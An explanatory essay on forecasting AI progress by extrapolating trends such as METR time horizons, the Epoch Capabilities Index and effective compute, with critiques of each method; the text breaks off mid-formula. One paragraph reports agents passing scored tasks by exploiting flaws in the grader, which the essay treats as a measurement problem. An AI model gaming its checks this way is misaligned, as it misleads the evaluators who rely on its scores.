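# Extrapolating AI capability trends over three to five years, and what "qualitatively different" means

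## What does the claim say, and what does a reader need to know to judge it?

Forecasters often predict the progress of artificial intelligence by extrapolation, which means measuring how fast AI systems have improved over the past few years and extending that rate into the future. Many also claim that if AI keeps improving at its present rate, the systems of three to five years from now will be qualitatively different from today's, and not merely better. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a version with a shorter deadline in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that if scaling laws (fitted formulas that relate computing power to performance) hold "for only a year or two longer", the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

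That sounds like one prediction, but it joins three statements, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Some measure of AI capability has grown at a steady rate.
2. The measure will go on growing at that rate for three to five years.
3. A system that far along the measure would differ in kind from today's systems.

### How developers build and test a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. It is a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the network predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. A program compares the prediction with the real text, computes the error (the loss) and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. As this repeats across trillions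 of words, the network picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because all of these help with prediction. The pretrained model is good at continuing documents but rather poor at following instructions.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the earlier form, people picked the more helpful of several answers. From 2024 developers also had marked success with problems that a computer can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass tests. The model writes out its reasoning at length, and training makes reasoning that leads to correct answers more likely. This kind of RL has driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains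 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

Developers can also use more computing power after training, when the model answers. A model writes in fragments of text called tokens. If it can write thousands of them before answering, it can try an approach, find the mistake and start again. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner roughly equates 100 tokens with a minute of human thought. At that rate, a few hundred tokens correspond to a few minutes' work, tens of thousands to half a working day, and millions to several months. Extra computing while the model answers can partly replace training. The chapter cites experiments with the board game Hex, in which Jones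 found in 2021 that about sixteen times more computing during play could replace ten times more in training.

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. Ordinary software executes the model's commands, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. The quality of this software can greatly affect how well the agent performs. *Situational Awareness* reports that on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in real codebases, GPT-4 solved about 2% of the problems on its own and 14 to 23% inside the agent system Devin. A score therefore depends on the model, its tools and the computing power it is allowed, and a rising score may come from a change in any of the three.

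A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that models went from low single digits on one benchmark, SWE-bench, to near the maximum in two years. A test with scores that high is "saturated" and can no longer separate a good model from a better one. A percentage score also cannot pass 100, so it cannot grow exponentially for long. Forecasters therefore use measures with no built-in ceiling, chiefly the time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability) and the Epoch Capabilities Index (one score per model, estimated from many benchmarks). But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the latest update from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that measurement is becoming more difficult as models improve.

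### Why a straight line can mean exponential growth

On a logarithmic chart, equal distances up the page represent equal multiples (10, 100, 1,000) rather than equal amounts (10, 20, 30), as on an ordinary chart. AI forecasters need logarithmic charts because their quantities span such a wide range. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, has estimated training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The estimates in *Situational Awareness* are about 4 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2 (2019), 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 (2020) and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (2023). A logarithmic chart can show all three clearly on one page, but on an ordinary chart ten metres tall, with the highest GPT-4 estimate at the top, GPT-2 would be one millimetre from the bottom and GPT-3 seven and a half centimetres.

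If a line on such a chart is straight, it climbs the same distance every year, so the quantity grows by the same factor every year. That is what exponential growth means. In symbols, with *t* in years, the straight line is

$\log_{10} y = a + bt$, and therefore $y = 10^{a} \times (10^{b})^{t}$.

A quantity that grows by *b* orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year is multiplied by $10^{b}$ each year and doubles every $\log_{10} 2 / b$ years, or about 0.3/*b*. Aschenbrenner put the growth of training compute at half an order of magnitude a year. With *b* = 0.5, compute grows about 3.2-fold each year, doubles roughly every seven months and rises a hundredfold in four years.

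The estimated growth rate also depends heavily on which models are included. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was nearly two orders of magnitude and took one year, while a step of similar size from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took three. Aschenbrenner treated the earlier jump as a one-off and estimated his rate from a decade and a half of models, which seems the sounder choice. Fitting a line to these three models alone would have given a steeper trend.

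### How each step can fail while the others hold

The growth may not have been steady. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked at four measures and found that three sped up around the time that reasoning models, which are trained with RL to write out their working, arrived. The fourth, an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, was best fitted by a single straight line. Epoch suggests that WeirdML may miss the gains because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL training has not concentrated on. Epoch also notes that having only about one year of earlier data makes a change in the trend hard to detect. The present rate may therefore be only a couple of years old on some measures, though on WeirdML it may not have changed. The faster rate could still continue, and the systems it leads to could still be different in kind, but the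 argument that they will be is weaker because the reason for trusting the trend was its long, steady record.

Even if the record is sound, the growth could stop. *Situational Awareness* itself warns that developers were already training on much of the usable text on the internet by 2024, and that without new methods there was "a very real chance things stall out". Anthropic concedes that its exponential curves may turn out to be S-curves, which level off, and that chip production or electricity could run short before ideas do. It thinks a stall is unlikely because every capability it can measure has followed the same curve and none has started to level off. That is some evidence, but not much, because an S-curve also looks exponential until its growth slows.

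Even if the trend continues for five years, AI may not become qualitatively different. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky compares this sort of forecasting to watching a pan of water heat up. The water doesn't bubble at 70° Fahrenheit or at 150°, but a person with a thermometer can still predict that it will bubble at 212°. That prediction depends on knowing the boiling point of water, and nobody has established an equivalent for AI. Karnofsky also acknowledges a more basic problem, which is that he knows of no scale for "impressiveness" that experts would not dispute fiercely. He describes one researcher calling a new result huge while another calls it a minor advance.

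Recent evidence partly supports this worry. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, although progress on automatically checkable tasks remained exponential. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real work is much messier than benchmark work, and that AI can finish only much shorter real tasks than the charts imply. He says the length of real tasks AI could finish at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence for a growth rate, but the difference in task length is harder to dismiss. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*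 lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work among the field's four biggest unresolved questions.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the same data, argues that at least one of three things must be true: models can score near the maximum on the benchmarks without reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), the recent pace is temporary, or AGI is due in the late 2020s. AGI here means roughly an AI that matches people at most knowledge work. The post takes the measured pace as given, so it leaves out the possibility that the measurements were misleading from the start.

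### Where the claim comes from

In January 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt began a series of posts called "More Is Different for AI", centred on *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022). He took the phrase "more is different" from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that a large enough change in quantity can produce unexpected new behaviour. Uranium, for example, gives a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed densely together. Steinhardt found the same pattern in the history of AI. Around 1995 cheaper storage made it practical for machines to learn from data, and around 2015 cheaper computing made deep neural networks practical. In 2020 GPT-3 turned out to be able to learn a task from a few examples in its instructions, which nobody had trained it to do. His last example, from 2021, was "grokking", in which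 a network that has memorised its training problems suddenly begins to solve new ones after much longer training.

The gaps between these cases shorten, and Steinhardt took that as a reason to expect more such breaks, though he granted that he might have picked his examples selectively. He reasoned that if new kinds of behaviour keep appearing, extrapolation alone is a poor guide, because what matters most may not be part of any existing trend.

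In *Situational Awareness*, published on 4 June 2024, Aschenbrenner drew almost the opposite lesson. He argued that models had gone from roughly preschooler to able high-schooler in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and that the trends implied another jump of that size by 2027. He based this on growth in "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. He estimated that it grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and expected another 3 to 6 over the following four years, with a best guess of 5. His yearly rates, half an order of magnitude each for hardware and algorithms, add up to only 4 over that time, so the best guess depends on extra growth, such as from the larger of the two computing clusters he thought possible. He also counted "unhobbling", meaning tools, longer working time and other changes that turn a chatbot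 into an agent. He found it "strikingly plausible" that models would do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and held that this required only belief in "straight lines on a graph".

The trend lines, however, track compute and efficiency. The school ages are Aschenbrenner's impressions, and he called the comparison with human development highly imperfect. The compute figures don't guarantee that the next 100,000-fold increase will produce as large a step as the last one did. Kannegieter (2024), who reviewed the series that August in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that its case rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

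The most prominent people making the claim today, including Amodei, lead the companies that build the models. They see results before anyone else, but they also have products to sell and investors to satisfy.

### Why three to five years

The next model release cannot settle a claim about 2030, because rival growth rates give fairly similar answers over one year and separate only later. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI can complete now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months in the earlier trend. After one year, the faster rate gives an eightfold increase and the slower one a bit more than threefold. After four years, the increases are about 4,000-fold and 116-fold. Two forecasters who agree on how good the new model is can therefore still differ by a factor of about 35 in their four-year forecasts.

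Growth in inputs may also run out during this period. Companies have raised spending on a single model from around a million dollars towards the billions, and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicts that they will reach the limit of what they can afford by about the end of the decade. After that, spending could grow only about as fast as the economy. Aschenbrenner infers that AGI either will come during this build-up or may be a long way off. This inference assumes that computing power matters most, but sceptics and believers can both accept the narrower point that such a fast build-up cannot go on for long.

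People have to make decisions before they know whether the forecast is right. A company that orders a data centre this year is betting on demand several years from now. Amodei argues that Congress can take several years to act on a problem, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses. By his figures, a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, so a typical candidate that enters now will get its final decision after the forecast period ends.

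## What do the main measures of AI progress record, and where do they stand?

A forecast over several years needs a measure that can still distinguish between models at the end of the period, which a single benchmark rarely can. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI launched in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the test saturated, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The original set had 50 problems, but the changes can hardly explain most of the jump.

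A benchmark can't separate models that all score near zero or near full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the first GPT model and GPT-2, which would both score zero on FrontierMath although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading. FrontierMath's Tier 4 could separate the best models for about fourteen months, which is too short a record to support a forecast of three to five years. The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are meant to cover much longer periods.

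### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which used 170 tasks, mostly in software. Sixty-six take a person between one and thirty seconds; one of these is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take from about a minute to around thirty hours. They include finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another, which takes just under an hour. The last seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning engineering.

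METR had skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks, and recorded how long the successful attempts took. It then ran 13 models from 2019 to 2025 on the same tasks and used a program to score each attempt. METR's accompanying post, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), explains that task length is a reasonable measure because agents seem to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with the skills needed for single steps. The human times also predicted quite well which tasks a model would complete.

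The last step is to fit a curve for each model. If *t* is the time a task takes a skilled person, the model's chance of completing it is

$P(\text{success}) = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$.

This is a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones. The fitting program looks for the values of *h* and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply the curve falls each time the task doubles in length. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, at the length where the odds of success are four to one:

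$h_{80} = h \times 2^{-\ln 4/\beta}$.

For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, or about 3.4 doublings, which makes β roughly 0.4. With that value, the formula gives a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task, 43% on an eight-hour task and 30% on a twenty-hour task. The curve is fairly flat, so the model will fail at many tasks far below its 50% horizon and complete some far above it.

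These are human working times, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task much faster than a person would.

### The values so far

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR (2026) revised its tasks and software in January but did not re-test models from before 2023, so it combined their old values with the new ones. The combined series gave the same doubling time, 196 days, but fit a straight line slightly less well. METR's figure for the original chart is seven months, though news reports sometimes give it as four, as Newsroom America does.

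*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons for several models: about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last figure was double that of the previous leader, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

The 12-hour figure is also very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, and David Rein of METR told readers of the chart, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest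 tasks in the set, and few very long ones remained that could show where it starts to fail, so the interval extends much further above 12 hours than below.

Because there are so few long tasks, small statistical choices can affect the results. In March, METR (2026) reported that it had corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape when there is little data. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones. This change is small compared with a doubling, but the newest models strongly influence estimates of the recent trend.

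METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, later put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours and described values above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks then in use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the same model's time horizon at 80% success at about 4 hours. The longest tasks limit the time horizon that can be measured, and the best models had reached that limit by the spring of 2026.

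Kinniment and colleagues responded in November 2026 with a larger set of tasks. Newsroom America reports that it includes the judgement tasks and others that would take people far longer than those in the original set.

The longer tasks make it possible to measure longer horizons, but their human times are estimates. Cotra had already noted that in the older set the times for long tasks were more often guesses than measurements. Timing several specialists on a task of many days is expensive, and many of them will fail. If the estimates for long tasks are twice what people would really need, the best models' horizons will come out twice as long as they should. If only the estimates for long tasks are inflated, the trend will also look steeper than it is.

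The time-horizon scale is also uneven in the middle. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 models. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, which means half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for models than two-minute ones. Elsewhere, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

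Most of the rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes falls within that flat stretch, so the chart probably exaggerates it. The later gains, from 40 minutes to several hours, are harder to discount for this reason, because longer tasks in that range really are more difficult for models.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The ECI starts from scores that already exist. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, give every model *m* a capability $C_m$, and every benchmark *b* a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. They then assume that

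$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$,

where σ is the logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is high if the benchmark's problems are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from solving few of them to solving most. Task length, computing power and release date do not enter the formula.

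Epoch can place old and new benchmarks on the same scale because it has tested some models on both. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 3. Model X scores 82% on the easier one and model Z scores 82% on the harder one, and nobody has run either model on the other benchmark. Model Y scores 99% on the easier benchmark and 50% on the harder one. Since σ(3 × 0.5) is about 82%, X is half a unit above the difficulty of the easier benchmark and Z is half a unit above that of the harder one. Y's scores place it about one and a half units above the easier benchmark and level with the harder one. The two benchmarks are therefore about one and a half units apart, and so are X and Z.

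The real calculation does this for all models and benchmarks at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A program searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. Many sets of numbers fit equally well, because adding a constant to every capability and difficulty, or stretching the whole scale and shrinking the slopes to match, leaves the predicted scores unchanged. To fix the scale, they set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. Epoch's published index uses the same method with newer data and a scale that has larger numbers.

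A single number leaves out a model's particular strengths. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Still, the formula accounted for about 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

The scale is least certain at the top, for much the same reason as the time horizon. When Ho and colleagues wrote, hardly any model did well on the newest benchmarks, and little can be learned from low scores except that a test is too hard. They estimated that the hardest benchmarks were well beyond the best models, but warned that these difficulty estimates were probably too high. Models saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, one of the hardest, within a year. That fits the warning, though fast progress could also explain it.

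On Epoch AI's published index, GPT-4 had 125.8 points in March 2023, o1 had 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 had 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra had 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on Astra. The Russian technology site iXBT reports, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), that Epoch puts the growth since late 2024 at 14 points a year, while OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The two figures cover different periods and probably different sets of tests, so the gap between them is less informative than their rough agreement. These scores also leave out newer models, as thezvi's *AI #196* discusses a later version of Astra, Astra 6.2, and Google's Gemini Neon.

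### What a point on the index is worth

A steady gain of 14 points a year isn't necessarily steady progress in any ordinary sense, because the points have no fixed meaning outside the formula. Within the formula, equal gains can change benchmark scores by different amounts. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, a gain of half a unit raises a model's score from 50% to 82% if its capability starts level with the benchmark's difficulty, but from 98.9% to 99.8% if it starts one and a half units above. The order of the models is fairly trustworthy, but the distances between them depend on the shape of the curve, which Ho and colleagues chose for simplicity.

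One way to give the distances a meaning is to compare them with the time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of METR's horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variation, against a median of 62% for the single benchmarks with enough data to try. The fitted relation is

$h \approx e^{3.69C - 4.58}$ minutes.

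It gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5, close to METR's values. This agreement is useful because the two measures use different methods, but both draw heavily on coding and other checkable work, so they could share its biases.

Under this relation, each equal step in capability multiplies the task length by the same factor. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a similar rule of thumb for the published index: about five points double the 80% horizon. Five points would then add one minute to a one-minute horizon and four hours to a four-hour one. Whether these are equal amounts of progress depends on what one wants to use the model for.

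The number of ECI points per doubling of the 50% time horizon is not constant either. From GPT-4 to o1, the index rose by 16.5 points and the horizon grew tenfold, which is five points per doubling. From o1 to GPT-5, the index rose by 7.7 points and the horizon grew about four and a half times, or roughly three and a half points per doubling. The horizons are rounded and uncertain, so the difference may be noise. But the ratio used to convert a new model's ECI score into hours could easily be off by a third, and there was little to check it against beyond the range of METR's old tasks.

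### Criticism of the time horizon

METR's chart has been unusually influential for a graph about software tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which called the chart the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, and a Google DeepMind engineer, who said it introduced many people to the idea that AI will matter greatly. Witkin, a critic of the chart, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR used too few human testers.

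The complaint about testers has some merit. For the 104 longer tasks in the 2025 study, METR had 558 human attempts, of which 286 succeeded, an average of fewer than three successes per task. The recorded times come from the people who succeeded, so they may be too short for hard tasks, where those who failed might have needed much longer. This bias would make the models look less capable than they are.

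A larger bias favours the models, because METR's testers knew their field but were new to the code they worked on. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the regular maintainers. The models' results on these jobs matched their measured horizons only when METR used the contractors' times. If the same ratio applied to Opus 4.6, its 12-hour horizon would be between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours of work for someone who knows the code.

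METR's original paper had already tested the most obvious worry about realism. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they had improved about as fast on these as on tidier ones. Repeating the analysis on SWE-bench Verified also showed exponential growth, with an even shorter doubling time. The similar rates of improvement matter because an error of constant proportion doesn't change the growth rate. If every horizon is ten times too long, correcting the error moves the line on the logarithmic chart down without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues conceded that their tests could detect only large differences in the trend, and that progress on the full range of a software engineer's work might be meaningfully slower.

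AI companies' internal data now allow a more direct comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents were completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through only these two points, each placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% success rate on tasks of just over two hours and 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes. Naam analysed OpenAI's figures in more detail, adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and similarly estimates 16 minutes for 80% success. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes. The horizons predicted from the models' ECI scores are 33 times longer than his figure for OpenAI and 41 times longer than his figure for Google.

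Those gaps are much larger than the 5 to 18 times that unfamiliarity with the code could explain. Part of the excess may come from the conversion, because Naam compares the real figures with predicted horizons rather than measured ones. The more important disagreement is about whether the gap is constant. If it is growing, as Naam infers from the slow rise in OpenAI's figures, METR can defend neither the level nor the slope of its trend. But according to iXBT, OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If researchers now delegate harder work of the same length, the success rate will understate how much the agents have improved.

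Any measure based on task length alone also averages over different kinds of work, and the kind of work evidently affects success a great deal. In the OpenAI figures, agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for language models, objects to measuring time horizons at a 50% success rate. Few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which Kwa and colleagues found were roughly five times shorter but had grown at a similar rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was nearly eleven times shorter. That model set a record at 50%, but The Decoder notes that its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. Marcus's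 objection therefore weakens claims about a particular release more than claims about the long trend. A 50% success rate can still be valuable where attempts are easy to check and failures do no harm, as with a proof that software can verify, but it is of little use where someone has to redo the work to find out whether it is right.

The estimated horizon also depends, less visibly, on how the evaluator treats cheating. A program scores METR's tasks, so an agent can sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. The evaluator has to decide whether to count such a pass as a success. When a model's success rate falls as slowly with task length as Opus 4.5's does, this decision can change the estimate as much as several months of progress would. Suppose that such a model passes half of the tasks at some length, and that one in five of those passes is a cheat. Counting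 the cheats as failures lowers its success rate at that length from 50% to 40%. If the slope stays the same and cheating is similarly common at other lengths near the horizon, this cuts the estimated horizon roughly in half.

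## How do forecasters carry a trend three to five years forward?

A scoring change that halves a model's time horizon has little effect on a long forecast. If horizons double every 3.6 months, it delays every projected value by 3.6 months. An error in the growth rate affects the forecast much more because it compounds. Forecasters choose that rate in several ways, and a few methods don't use one.

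### Extending a single measure

The simplest method needs only the present value of a measure and its doubling time. If the time horizon is now $h_0$ and doubles every *T* months, then after *t* months it is

$h(t) = h_0 \times 2^{t/T}$.

Early in 2026, Cotra used this method to forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The best model had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised the central guess to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles.

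The result seems to have landed near the top of that range. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information on METR's November update. According to that report, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and rounded, but they are good enough for an example. At that rate, the horizon grows about 10 times in one year, 1,000 times in three years and 100,000 times in five. With the older seven-month doubling time, it grows about 35 times in three years and 380 times in five.

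The company records that Naam used against METR's chart suggest a lower starting point. OpenAI estimates that in March its agents succeeded at 23% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 13% of those that take four to eight, well below the October rates. A logistic curve through the two March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The October horizon was 2.2 hours, which implies a doubling time of around five months. This rate is rougher than METR's because the curve is based on only two points.

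The table carries all three forward, counting 40 hours to a working week and 2,000 to a working year.

| Starting 50% horizon | Doubling time | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (METR's tasks) | 3.6 months | 20 working years | 2,100 working years |
| 40 hours (METR's tasks) | 7 months | 35 working weeks | 7.6 working years |
| 2.2 hours (OpenAI's research tasks) | 5 months | 8 working weeks | 4.5 working years |

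Even the lowest row would be a large change from today, but some of these entries are hard to interpret. Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years on his proof of Fermat's last theorem, so a person has done a task close to 7.6 working years long. A task of twenty working years could be a scholar's life's work or software that twenty engineers build in a year. An AI that could reliably do one-month parts of the software project and fit them together might finish it without having a twenty-year horizon. The scholar's work may take twenty years because each step depends on what the scholar learned from the last, in which case it can't be divided this way.

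Nobody can time people on such tasks either. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) already had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. At the faster rate, the horizon passes a forty-year career after about three years and three months. Beyond that point no single person could complete the task, so the horizon can no longer be defined as the time a skilled person takes. A forecaster could switch to the working time of a team, but that would be a new measure, and nobody has a trend for it. The top right entry in the table is therefore arithmetic, not a forecast of anything one could observe.

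The weakest assumption is that the rate stays constant. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and developers can no longer expand it faster than other uses of compute. If the fast rate lasts one more year and the seven-month rate then returns, the horizon after three years would be about two working years instead of twenty, and after five years about 23 instead of 2,100.

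### Extending a composite index

Forecasters who distrust a single set of tasks can extrapolate an index built from many benchmarks. They take the estimated capabilities of models that set a record at their release, fit a straight line to these by date, and extend it.

Ho and colleagues did this in October 2025. They found a rise of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67, and projected a score of around 4.4 by October 2028. That is roughly 1.8 units above GPT-5, or twice the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5. (Three years at 0.55 make only 1.65 units. The rest probably arises because the fitted line ran slightly above GPT-5's own score.)

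They converted a score of 4.4 into a time horizon to show what a model with that score could do, and got 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. This agrees only loosely with their published formula, which gives about 1,900 hours for that score, or 11 weeks counted round the clock and 48 counted in forty-hour weeks. The interval is wide because the formula is exponential. The two ends of the growth estimate differ by only 0.22 units a year, but after three years the gap is 0.66 units, which the formula turns into a factor of eleven.

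The method's weakest assumption is that a point will keep the same meaning. Ho and colleagues suggest thinking in familiar steps, such as "GPT-4 to GPT-5", but concede that people's impressions of models are vague and that it is hard to say which tasks a system two such steps ahead could perform.

The same problem arises with Epoch's published index. At about 14 points a year, the index would rise 42 points in three years, and GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are 41 points apart. If the trend holds, the best model of late 2029 will be about as far above Astra as Astra is above GPT-4. This is probably the most intuitive form of the three-year forecast, since many people have used both models. But the index is a fitted scale, and the same gain higher up may not bring as much that is new or useful.

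By the rule of thumb that every five points double the 80% horizon, a 42-point gain would mean 8.4 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, and a horizon about 340 times as long. The rule should also roughly fit past 50% horizons, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates over the long run. Starting from GPT-4's 4 minutes, a 41-point gain should have raised the 50% horizon about 300-fold, to 20 hours. The November figure is about 40 hours. An error of a factor of two is quite good for a 600-fold rise, especially as METR changed its tasks along the way.

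A rule that fits the past this well can still give a poor forecast. The rise from GPT-4 to Astra averages about 4.5 points per doubling instead of five. At that ratio, the next 42 points would multiply the horizon by about 650 instead of 340. At 3.5 points per doubling, the ratio between o1 and GPT-5, the same 42 points would multiply it by about 4,000.

The rule does worse on real work. OpenAI's internal version of the index has been rising by about 16 points a year, or nearly 10 points between March and October. By the rule, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks should have almost quadrupled over those months, but curves fitted to OpenAI's figures put it at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Both values are well outside the range of task lengths OpenAI reports, so they could easily be wrong, but the slow growth agrees with Naam's finding in *The Most Important Charts in AI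 are Wrong*. The rule misses by much less at 50% success, where the curves show 1.4 doublings and the rule implies 1.9. A forecaster interested in work that nobody checks should therefore be wary of converting index points into hours.

### Projecting effective compute

Other methods start from the inputs. The forecaster projects effective compute, decides how much of it a given ability requires, and predicts the date when the projected compute reaches that amount.

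Estimating the requirement is the hard part. Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" based its estimate on the computation the human brain performs, and arrived at a median date of 2050 for transformative AI. Aschenbrenner's comparison of models with schoolchildren is a more informal version of the same step. Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach instead derives a requirement from scaling laws for loss.

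Human text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss, *E*. A real model trained with compute *C* has a higher loss, *L(C)*. The difference between them measures how much evidence each token gives a perfect judge who is trying to tell the model's text from a person's. A judge who wants odds of *K* to one needs, on average, about

$N \approx \dfrac{\ln K}{L(C) - E}$

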